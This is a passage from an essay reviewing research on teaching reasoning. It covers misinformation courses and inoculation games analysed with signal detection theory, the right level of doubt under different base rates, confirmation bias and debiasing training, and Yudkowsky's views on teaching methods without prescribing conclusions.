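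In the weeks after the last class, interviewers asked students how accurate they thought eight health stories were. Four of the stories were true, and six had not come up in class. Students from the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling the true stories from the false ones, an ability that researchers call discernment. The estimate includes everyone interviewed in the villages assigned to the course, although only about half of the students attended all four classes.

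Four months after the course, interviewers telephoned 2,059 of the students. The effect on health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations. It was 0.31 for political stories that had spread during India's 2024 general election, even though the teachers had avoided politics. Parents of students from the misinformation course were also better at judging health stories, by 0.27 standard deviations. They may have learnt from their children or from the summaries the children took home.

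These measures of belief show wider transfer than most of the calibration experiments did. The course apparently worked without teaching much theory, since students who took it were no better than the others at answering questions about confirmation bias and media bias. The students also became slightly more doubtful of true stories as well as false ones, but four months later this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

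The researchers in the trial hired teachers separately for the two courses, and those who taught about misinformation included journalists, professors and fact checkers. Better teaching may therefore explain some of the difference. It is also unclear from the trial which part of the misinformation course mattered.

The length of a course may matter. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports an earlier trial by Badrinathan, with 1,224 participants in India during the 2019 election, in which a single hour of in-person training had no overall effect. But that trial differed from the one in Bihar in its participants and subject as well as its length. Badrinathan told the journalist Schoenberger that the next study, in Brazilian public schools, will compare two ways of teaching.

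Amar and colleagues also tested whether the course changed students' behaviour. They let students enter a lottery for a subscription to either a respectable newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors", who would give up time to help local government dispel false rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course had no detectable effect on these choices. It had some effect among boys, and the researchers suggest the difference arises because girls in Bihar have less freedom to take on a public role.

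Students were more willing to keep quiet than to object, even among friends. Those who had taken the course were more likely to say they wouldn't pass on a friend's false story, but no more likely to say they would correct the friend.

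## Telling better judgement from general disbelief

The students in Bihar came to doubt true stories slightly more, as well as false ones. A course could make students doubt true stories much more and still look like a success if they were tested only on false claims, because a student who believed nothing would get full marks.

Suppose a teacher shows two students 50 true headlines and 50 false ones, and asks which they believe. Before a course in scepticism, each student believes 40 of the true headlines and 20 of the false ones. Afterwards, student A believes 30 true and 10 false, and student B believes 40 true and 10 false. Both now believe half as many false headlines, but A also believes ten fewer true ones. A therefore still judges 70 of the 100 headlines correctly, while B's score rises from 70 to 80.

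### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates better judgement from general disbelief. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who called every blip a plane would never miss one, but would raise many false alarms.

When a student judges headlines, a hit is accepting a true headline and a false alarm is accepting a false one. (Stafford does the reverse and counts catching a false headline as a hit.) The theory assumes that each headline strikes the student as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. The student accepts every headline whose plausibility is above some cut-off, called the response criterion.

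If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of headline, two formulas describe the student:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25, z(80%) is 0.84, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average true headline and the average false one. The criterion, c, is positive if the student leans towards rejecting headlines and negative if the student leans towards accepting them.

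Before the course, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. After the course, it is still about 1.1 for student A (0.25 + 0.84), but rises to about 1.7 for student B (0.84 + 0.84).

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Student A afterwards | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Student B afterwards | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.7 | 0 |

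A simpler measure of discernment subtracts belief in false items from belief in true ones. It works for A and B, but it can also rise when someone has only become more doubtful. A credulous student might accept 47 true headlines and 34 false ones, then grow more doubtful and accept 40 and 20. Her score rises from 13 to 20 because she dropped twice as many false headlines as true ones, but her d′ stays at about 1.1. Someone who accepts nearly everything can reject many false headlines before she rejects many true ones.

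If students rate headlines on a scale, researchers don't have to assume bell curves. They treat each point on the scale as the cut-off and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true headline above every false one.

### Games that teach people to spot manipulation

In Bad News, a browser game that takes about fifteen minutes, players run a fake news site and try to win followers by impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and stirring up emotions. Psychologists call this method inoculation because, like a vaccine, a mild dose of manipulation is meant to help people resist it later. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported a randomised experiment in which playing the game made people rate misleading posts as less reliable, a fairly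 large effect (d = 0.60).

People in that experiment had also rated true posts, but the paper left those ratings out. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data. Among people who played Bad News, the area under the curve rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, which could be chance. But they became clearly more willing to call any post unreliable (d = 0.47).

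Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did the same for five papers in all, on Bad News and a shorter game about Covid-19, Go Viral!. The games improved discrimination by just 0.08 standard deviations and increased general doubt by 0.41, compared with playing Tetris or no game. The margin of error for the first figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the games may have improved discrimination somewhat.

The choice of test items can also make general doubt look like better judgement. In the largest of the studies, with 13,564 players, discrimination did improve slightly (d = 0.17). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the two true posts in the test, which were so obviously true that more doubtful players would still accept them. The three false posts were more ambiguous, so the added doubt mainly affected how players judged those. In a study of Go Viral!, players discriminated better a week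 later, but so did people who had played Tetris, apparently because the later test was easier.

Other brief warnings can also make people doubt true claims. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues showed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, the news coverage lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale and in true claims by 0.13 points. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by more than 0.35 points and in true claims by about 0.1 or less, so the gap between belief in true and false claims grew.

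Results in Poland were broadly similar, but Hong Kong showed no clear effects. People lost belief in particular true statements, but their trust in institutions such as the press and science hardly changed in any of the three places. In the United States, the only place with a follow-up, all the effects had disappeared a week later. The test used only three true claims and two false ones, and Hoes and colleagues compared average ratings, so their results can't fully separate sensitivity from criterion.

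### Telling players when they are wrong

Some of the inoculation researchers replied in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) that critics had exaggerated the harm. They argued that someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale still thinks it reliable. This is reasonable, but it applies to the benefits as well. When people played Harmony Square, a similar game, their ratings of false posts fell by 0.38 points and their ratings of true posts by 0.36, so if the drop for true posts is too small to matter, the drop for false posts is too.

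Leder and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a short exercise at the end of each game, in which players judged four or five headlines and learnt whether their judgements were right. A player who called a true headline misleading got a warning against being too sceptical. The table shows how average ratings on the seven-point scale changed between the start and end of the game.

| | False posts, no feedback | True posts, no feedback | False posts, with feedback | True posts, with feedback |
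|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| Bad News | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.20 |

With feedback, players' trust in false posts fell somewhat less than without it, but their trust in true posts rose. Players were not randomly assigned to the two versions, because the games ran with feedback in some months and without it in others. Two smaller experiments randomly assigned some players to receive feedback after playing Bad News. A week later, players told only whether each answer was right rated false posts about 0.35 standard deviations lower than the other players did, and true posts about 0.47 higher, after adjusting for initial ratings.

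The exercise may account for all of that difference, since nobody in these experiments got feedback without playing a game. Some of the gains are also smaller in a signal detection analysis. After Bad News with feedback, the gap between ratings of true and false items grew by 0.27 standard deviations on a validated set of eight headlines. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, improved by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance.

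### Two syntheses that disagree

Larger analyses have not settled the argument. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more doubtful overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found instead that inoculation and media literacy training made people more doubtful overall but didn't improve their discrimination. Feedback had no clear effect on either. Paying people did improve discrimination, which suggests that some errors come from lack of effort.

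Stafford became more inclined to believe that inoculation works after reading the work of Simchon and colleagues, but remained cautious because all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group tends to write false posts with unusually obvious signs of manipulation, the same flaw could affect every result. This is a milder form of the problem of one source repeated several times, because the experiments tested different people.

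The choice of posts gives some reason for this worry. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that researchers wrote many of the misleading posts themselves and chose the posts mainly for their use of a manipulation technique, whether or not they contained some truth. A player who learns to spot emotional language will do well on such posts, but could still reject an accurate report by an angry journalist or accept a lie told calmly.

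The critics have also run further tests. An earlier study in India found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing Bad News. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same design and found no evidence of improvement. Two of these three researchers wrote the original critique, so their result does not independently confirm it either. An experiment that the two camps designed together, using items both had accepted in advance, would be more convincing than pooling old data again.

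Results are harder to interpret when the analysis doesn't separate sensitivity from criterion. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a synthesis of 49 experiments, reports a large gain in discernment (d = 0.76) and a much smaller fall in belief in misinformation (d = 0.27). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham say that most research in the field compares average ratings, so some of that gain may be a change of criterion, like that of the credulous student whose scores fell from 47 and 34 to 40 and 20.

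### How much doubt is right?

A stricter criterion isn't always a mistake. It depends partly on what each kind of error costs. Omar would lose £60 if he bought useless capsules, and would miss out on £240 (the £300 benefit less the price) if he refused capsules that worked. He should buy them if the odds that they work are better than 60 to 240, which is the 20% threshold he used. In general, it makes sense to accept a claim when

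odds that it is true > cost of accepting it if false ÷ cost of rejecting it if true

The odds depend on how many of the claims a person meets are false, as well as on how plausible this one looks. The teacher's test made half of the headlines false. Suppose instead that students meet 1,000 headlines, of which 50 are false, and accept the same percentages of true and false ones as they did in the test:

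| | True headlines rejected | False headlines accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 190 | 20 | 210 |
| Student A afterwards | 380 | 10 | 390 |
| Student B afterwards | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A did as well on the test after the course as before it, but here A makes nearly twice as many errors after the course. The extra doubt leads A to reject ten more false headlines but also 190 more true ones, so it helps only if believing a falsehood is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth. Even B makes four times as many errors as someone who believes every headline.

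The results reverse where most claims are false. If 900 of 1,000 advertisements for miracle cures are false, A's stricter criterion rejects 20 more true claims but 180 more false ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best criterion for any mixture is

c = ln[(share false ÷ share true) × (cost of accepting a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When half the items are false and both errors cost the same, this gives zero, which is B's criterion. When 5% are false, a student with a d′ of 1.1 should use a criterion of about −2.7, and so accept practically everything. A student with a higher d′ can stay closer to zero, because the headlines themselves tell that student more.

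People may not carry a test's criterion into daily life. They might be suspicious in a test that is obviously about fake news and relax when they open a newspaper they trust. But a course that rewards students for rejecting half of what they see has them practise a level of doubt that suits few readers. A University of Zurich statement about the work of Hoes and colleagues stresses that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?* reports that people consume very little misinformation overall and that a small minority consume most of it. That minority may need more doubt than everyone else.

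Most people already seem to err on the side of doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People told true news from false quite well (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). Pfänder and Altay concluded that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from reducing their belief in false news.

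Researchers disagree about whether believing false news or rejecting true news does more harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued that rejecting good evidence for Covid-19 vaccines probably does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease. Leder and colleagues replied with research from the United Kingdom, where vaccine uptake was lower in regions whose residents were more susceptible to fake news, but was not clearly related to belief in real news. That is only a correlation between regions. Which error is worse probably also depends on the subject, since wrongly dismissing a flood warning is more dangerous than wrongly dismissing a celebrity rumour.

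### What to put in the test

A teacher should therefore test students on both true and false claims, and report the acceptance rate for each. Several of the game studies had far too few true items for this, including one that used 18 false headlines and three true ones. The true items should also be about as hard to judge as the false ones, because students will accept "Paris is in France" however sceptical they become. A control group should take the same tests, because a change of items can easily look like learning, as it did with the Tetris players.

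A test with equal numbers of true and false headlines is convenient for measuring sensitivity. The teacher can then estimate how students would do outside the classroom by applying their acceptance rates to a more realistic mixture, as in the table of 1,000 headlines. Even with 50 headlines of each kind, chance can easily move one student's d′ by half a point, so B's improvement might be luck. The average for a class is more reliable.

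Arguments need the same treatment. Students who have just learnt a list of fallacies may start seeing them everywhere, so a teacher who sets only bad arguments can't tell whether they have learnt to recognise a fallacy or merely to object. It helps to pair arguments that have the same conclusion:

- "Nearly all the engineers who inspected the bridge think it is safe, so it probably is."
- "My favourite singer thinks the bridge is safe, so it probably is."

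A test can give students a good and a bad argument for the same conclusion, both of which appeal to an authority. A student who has heard that appeals to authority are fallacious might reject both. Because the conclusion is the same, students can't score well by accepting whatever they already believe. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite work by Heit and Rotello, who found that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If a class accepts fewer good arguments after the course than before, the teacher can add more good arguments to the exercises and tell students each time they reject one.

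## Looking for evidence against one's own view

A teacher who sets the two arguments about the bridge decides what students will judge. Outside a test, people choose which claims to check and how, and their existing beliefs affect both choices.

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he said whether each one fitted. Many students guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. These all fitted, so they announced their guess, which was wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students were right the first time they announced a rule.

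The answer to 8, 10, 12 is "yes" whether the rule is "up by two" or "increasing", so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. A student could try any number of such sets without learning which rule is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess "up by two" at once.

The students had no pride or politics at stake in these numbers, and seem to have gone wrong just by looking for examples of their guess. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that looking for examples is often a good way to test an idea. If the guess had been "any even numbers" and the rule "even numbers in increasing order", testing an example of the guess such as 6, 4, 2 would have exposed the mistake. The method fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, as Wason had arranged in his experiment.

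Confirmation bias includes both this habit of testing and the habit of interpreting and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The second habit is easier to see when people care about the answer. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view, and both sides said they had become more confident in their original view.

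### Seeing bias in everyone else

People who reason this way rarely notice it in themselves, though they readily suspect it of others. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, described various biases to 653 North American adults and asked how strongly they and the average respondent showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated themselves 4.20 on average and the average respondent 4.73 (d = 0.45). If everyone had judged accurately, the two averages would have matched. Feldman and colleagues found a larger gap (d = 1.00) in a preregistered replication of the first experiments on this bias blind spot.

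One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, where it doesn't show, and in others by watching what they do. Mandel's second experiment gave this only weak support. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on what anyone was thinking, even when they judged themselves, although the difference was somewhat larger when they judged others.

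Mandel and colleagues prefer a more mundane explanation. Respondents read in the questionnaire that a bias is common, so they reasonably conclude that the average respondent has it, but they read nothing about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% placed the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, and only 50% placed themselves there. If this explanation is right, the questionnaire creates part of the blind spot, and a teacher who begins with "people are biased" might too.

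### Can learning about biases make people worse?

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalled telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that the finding was great and that she would use it all the time.

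Another acquaintance of Yudkowsky's learnt that experts are overconfident, so he preferred his own elaborate and doubtful forecast to theirs. Yudkowsky then told him that clever people are good at arguing away evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something he disliked, the man accused him of arguing away evidence, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument". It can be used equally well against true and false claims, so it is no evidence against either.

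One commenter on the post had met people who find a bias pushing in each direction, declare that the two cancel out, and keep their original opinion. The commenter suggested that teachers say roughly how large each bias is, so students can't assume opposing biases are equal.

These are anecdotes, but Yudkowsky also cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people who knew more about politics judged political arguments more one-sidedly. However, knowing about politics is different from knowing about biases, and later research suggests that the effects of ability are less alarming.

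Keith Stanovich and Richard West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer and was asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51% said yes. The gap was just as large among the more intelligent students. Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs that tended to suit the people who held them, such as smokers' doubts about the harm of second-hand smoke. More intelligent students were no less biased on any of them.

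Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside, as in a logic problem where they must assume that everything people smoke is healthy. So more intelligent people can apparently reason against their own beliefs, but are no better than others at noticing when they need to.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something worse in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results like this one:

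| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" describes an experiment in which some participants used a table of results to judge whether a skin cream worked. Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. This was easy to miss because the largest number in the table was the 223 people who used the cream and improved. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that version, among participants who were poor with numbers, partisans were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Among those who were good with numbers, the gap was about 45 points. Perhaps the numerate participants accepted their first impression when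 they liked it, and calculated the percentages when they didn't.

The extra bias among numerate people has not replicated well. Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, and neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

The bias blind spot seems slightly larger in more able people, as West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) reported in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*. In both of their experiments, Mandel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between the blind spot and scores on an ability test, a weak link that accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected to the magazine's coverage of the 2012 paper,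 headlined "Why smart people are stupid", because West and colleagues had said that able people are less prone to most biases.

Cleverness, then, gives little protection against one-sided reasoning, and there is only weak evidence that it makes people more one-sided. Testing Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that lessons about biases can do harm, requires teaching people about biases and measuring what happens. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed 12 such studies. In one, people who watched a training video became slightly more prone to confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, but the change could have been chance. In most of the others, bias fell. But these studies measured bias with set problems, so they don't show what happens when people use the lessons in arguments, as Yudkowsky's mother was planning to do.

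Yudkowsky decided never to mention overconfidence to an audience without first explaining how people use such knowledge to attack views they dislike. He had no evidence that the order matters, but following it takes a teacher no extra effort.

### Three techniques

Someone who wants to give their own belief a fair chance to fail can do three things:

1. Before looking at the evidence, write down what would count against the belief, and how far it would lower your confidence.
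2. Choose the test that the belief is most likely to fail if it is false.
3. When the result arrives, ask whether you would have judged it the same way had it pointed in the other direction.

Priya has already begun on the first. She is 70% sure that the bus lane is to blame, and 50% sure that takings fell at least five points more than on Mill Road. Suppose she thinks such a gap would have a 65% chance of appearing if the lane is driving customers away, and a 15% chance if it isn't. (This fits her 50%, since 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15% = 50%.) By Bayes' rule:

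If the gap appears, the odds are 7 × 65 to 3 × 15, a probability of about 91%. If it doesn't, the odds are 7 × 35 to 3 × 85, or about 49%.

The two outcomes are equally likely, and the average of 91% and 49% is 70%, where she started. A person's present confidence must always equal the average of the confidence they might have after a test, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would make Priya surer, another must make her less sure. If she can't name a result that would lower her confidence, she has no reason to feel encouraged by the one she gets.

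For the second step, she could instead ask the shopkeepers whether trade has been poor. She reckons there is a 90% chance that most will say yes if the lane is to blame, but also a 70% chance if it isn't, because shopkeepers often say so. If her belief were false, it would have only a 30% chance of failing this test, against 85% in the comparison with Mill Road. Her belief could also fail the Mill Road test if it were true, which is why a failure lowers her confidence only to 49%. "Try to prove yourself wrong" is therefore slightly misleading advice, since she would learn nothing from a test that her belief would fail whether or not it was true.

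The third step is what psychologists call considering the opposite. Suppose the gap doesn't appear, and Priya remembers that a popular bakery on Mill Road closed in April, which could have reduced takings there. That may be a good objection, but she should ask whether she would have mentioned the bakery if the figures had favoured her.

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 by repeating the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some people to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way had it produced the opposite result. This second group no longer favoured the study that supported their side, and their views did not become more extreme. The first group may have tried just as hard, but they presumably thought they were already being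 fair, and the instruction gave them nothing specific to do.

Asking for one or two good reasons on the other side is probably best. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways a past event might have turned out differently became more certain that it had been inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many.

### A detective game and a video

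People in these experiments were told when to consider the opposite, but a course has to teach them to do it unprompted. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested two short lessons paid for by IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament. One was a 30-minute video that defined three biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies. The other was a computer game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, which took about an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions designed to elicit the same three biases. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their own decisions had been and worked through practice problems.

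In one such problem, a cook uses margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. The player has to test whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to bake another cake with sugar instead of honey and keep the other two substitutes, rather than make the tempting choice of using honey again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and 243 completed the session. These participants took a test of confirmation bias before and straight after the lesson, and 196 of them took it again eight weeks later. Participants also took a test, scored from 0 to 100, of how well they could recognise biases.

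| | Fall in confirmation bias straight after (d) | Fall after eight weeks (d) | Recognising biases: before, straight after, eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 | 36, 59, 48 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 | 35, 69, 51 |

Straight after the lesson, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases than people who had played the game, but worse at avoiding them. So a teacher who tests only whether students can recognise a bias may choose the wrong lesson. The players probably avoided biases better because the game gave them feedback and practice, though it also lasted twice as long as the video.

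The game taught three kinds of confirmation bias problem, and the test included three others. Eight weeks later, players had also improved on the three untaught kinds (d = 0.65), so they had learnt more than the answers to particular puzzles. But the test was a questionnaire, and players had already seen all six kinds of problem twice.

The experiment in the table had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the test. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. They were also less biased eight weeks later, apparently just from having taken the test before, although they improved less than people who had played games. Morewedge and colleagues also reported effects after three months, but in a second experiment on other biases, such as anchoring.

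### An unannounced business case

Daniel Kahneman doubted that such training would work outside the laboratory. In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, he said that reasoning needs cues, and that "the world doesn’t provide cues". *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the training without cues. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school, signed up for a free session with the detective game. They also had to solve a business case, some before playing and others after, in an ordinary class with a different teacher and no mention of the game.

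In the case, a racing team must decide whether to start a race on a cold day. Withdrawing would be expensive, and the story makes racing look attractive. One graph gives the temperature at each past race where the engine failed, and shows no clear pattern. A second graph gives the temperatures at the races where it didn't fail. Only someone who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

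In the analysis of 290 students, 72.2% of the untrained and 58.8% of the trained chose to race. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, so trained students were about 19% less likely to make the wrong choice (13.4 ÷ 72.2). The accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, and the version first published both gave 29%, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* still does. The abstract on the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, which fits the data. Korteling and colleagues mistook the relative reduction for the share of students who benefited, which is closer to 13%.

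Students chose their own sessions rather than being assigned at random, and those who signed up early may have been more careful people. Trained students scored higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, although the game itself might have caused that. The effect remained after adjusting for that score, grades, work experience and other differences. It also remained among 94 students who played within three days of doing the case, where 48% of the trained and 73% of the untrained chose to race. This is the best evidence against the objection, because early and late players should differ less within so short a period. The narrower comparison also matters because the full one is partly between different degree programmes. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so nearly everyone in a class that did the case weeks later had already played.

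It is less clear what the students had learnt. In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the others did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07). They gave slightly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08), but that difference could easily be chance. They mentioned temperature no more than the others did. If the game had taught them to search for contrary evidence, more of them would probably have found the pattern in the graphs. However, the students wrote their justifications after making the decision, so these may not match what they thought about beforehand.

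The training could instead have made students more cautious. Sellier and colleagues considered this because trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained after they adjusted for confidence. I don't think that settles the question, because withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one. The case therefore has the same weakness as a test made up only of false headlines. A second case in which the team ought to race would have shown whether trained students could tell when to race and when to withdraw.

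### Risk analysts and their students

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, used the racing case as a lesson instead of a test. They ran a session at a conference where experts were finishing their country's official assessment of risks such as floods and pandemics. The 71 analysts who took part were more than half of those in the country, which the researchers agreed not to name. The analysts and 118 master's students filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the racing case together, and then filled in a similar questionnaire.

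Before the training, analysts showed less confirmation bias than students. The researchers had expected this on questions about national risks, but it was also true on other subjects. After about 40 minutes of training, both groups showed less bias, by a similar amount, though neither was free of it. People's views of how biased they were compared with others had almost no relation to their actual bias.

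Everyone received the training, so the improvement may partly come from having just practised on similar questions. Half of each group took the two questionnaires in reverse order, which rules out an easier second questionnaire as the explanation, but not practice. The analysts took the second questionnaire straight after the lesson, so the results don't show whether they were less biased a week later, or whether their next assessment was any better.

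### Why other researchers found so little

Researchers who pooled many training studies in 2025 concluded that confirmation bias is very hard to reduce. Their conclusion seems to contradict all three of these studies, but several differences could explain the discrepancy.

The studies' different comparisons may partly explain why their results differ. Morewedge and Heerma van Voss compared people's scores before and after training, so the measured benefit includes any improvement from repeating the test. Sellier compared trained students with untrained ones and found a smaller effect.

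The lessons differ too. Korteling and colleagues describe a study in which adults learnt the definitions of biases and strategies against them. Four weeks later, they showed no clear improvement on any single bias. The detective game gives players feedback on their own decisions, and in several experiments with similar games, playing twice reduced confirmation bias more than playing once. If most courses consist of explanation, the average effect across courses will be small even if the best ones work. But Morewedge and Irene Scopelliti worked on all three of the encouraging studies, and the results would be more convincing if other groups got the same ones with their game.

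I suspect the biggest difference is in what people mean by confirmation bias. Korteling and colleagues point out that Sellier studied only how people test a hypothesis, and that students may have learnt a "trick" for doing so. The trick is worth knowing, since it would have solved Wason's puzzle. But the people playing the game had no long-held belief that honey improves cakes, and the business students had no loyalty to the racing team. The supporters and opponents of the death penalty were defending beliefs they already held, and skill at choosing a test may not help much with that.

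## Teaching methods without prescribing conclusions

People on both sides of the death penalty debate were less critical of evidence that supported their view. Teachers of reasoning have beliefs to defend too, and they choose the examples and mark the work. The usual ideal is that a teacher shows students how to weigh evidence and lets them reach their own views, so that two students who disagree can both get full marks.

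In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky imagines a course that never mentions or even hints at religion, but is judged by how many students have lost theirs five years later. Judging the course this way is in tension with the ideal of teaching methods without prescribing conclusions. The teacher must take every example from other subjects, and Yudkowsky suggested lessons on what counts as evidence, the pressure to conform, and failed scientific ideas such as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning materials.

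Yudkowsky did not regard the loss of religion as the ultimate aim. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, which is a sign of gas. Removing the bird does not clear the gas, and he thought getting rid of religion would likewise leave most of the underlying poor reasoning in place.

### A neutral method with a predicted result

In Yudkowsky's defence, if students get better at weighing evidence, and the evidence favours one answer, more of them should end up believing it. The ban on mentioning religion also stops the teacher from arguing for atheism or rewarding it in class. The prediction can also turn out to be wrong. If the students keep their faith as often as the control group, either they learnt little or their religion didn't depend on the mistakes the course corrects.

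A teacher who is sure religion is a mistake will blame the course when students keep their faith, and may keep rewriting it until they lose it. The course would then be good at producing atheists, whether or not it improved anyone's reasoning. A devout teacher could start with the same lessons and rewrite them to produce converts. Each teacher would think the other's best students had gone wrong, and surveying the students' beliefs couldn't show which teacher was right.

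Yudkowsky also judged individuals by their conclusions. He wrote that if a scientist is religious, we know the scientist isn't applying any explicit understanding of what evidence is. One of his examples was Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a well-known theorem about when rational people can disagree. Aumann may still have reasoned badly about religion, since people often apply a rule in one field and forget it in another. But to show that he did, someone would have to find the mistake, as Yudkowsky did with Jaynes's algebra.

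### Does reflection weaken religious belief?

Gervais and Norenzayan (2012), in *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, reported that even a slight nudge towards careful thought reduced religious belief. They showed 57 Canadian students pictures of either Rodin's statue *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then asked them to rate their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average was 41 after *The Thinker* and 62 after the discus thrower (d = 0.59). In three further experiments, people reported less religious belief after unscrambling sentences with words such as "reason" and "ponder", or when the questions were in a hard-to-read font (d = 0.31 to 0.44).

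All four differences only just reached statistical significance. This is a little suspicious, because with groups this small, at least one of the four experiments would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

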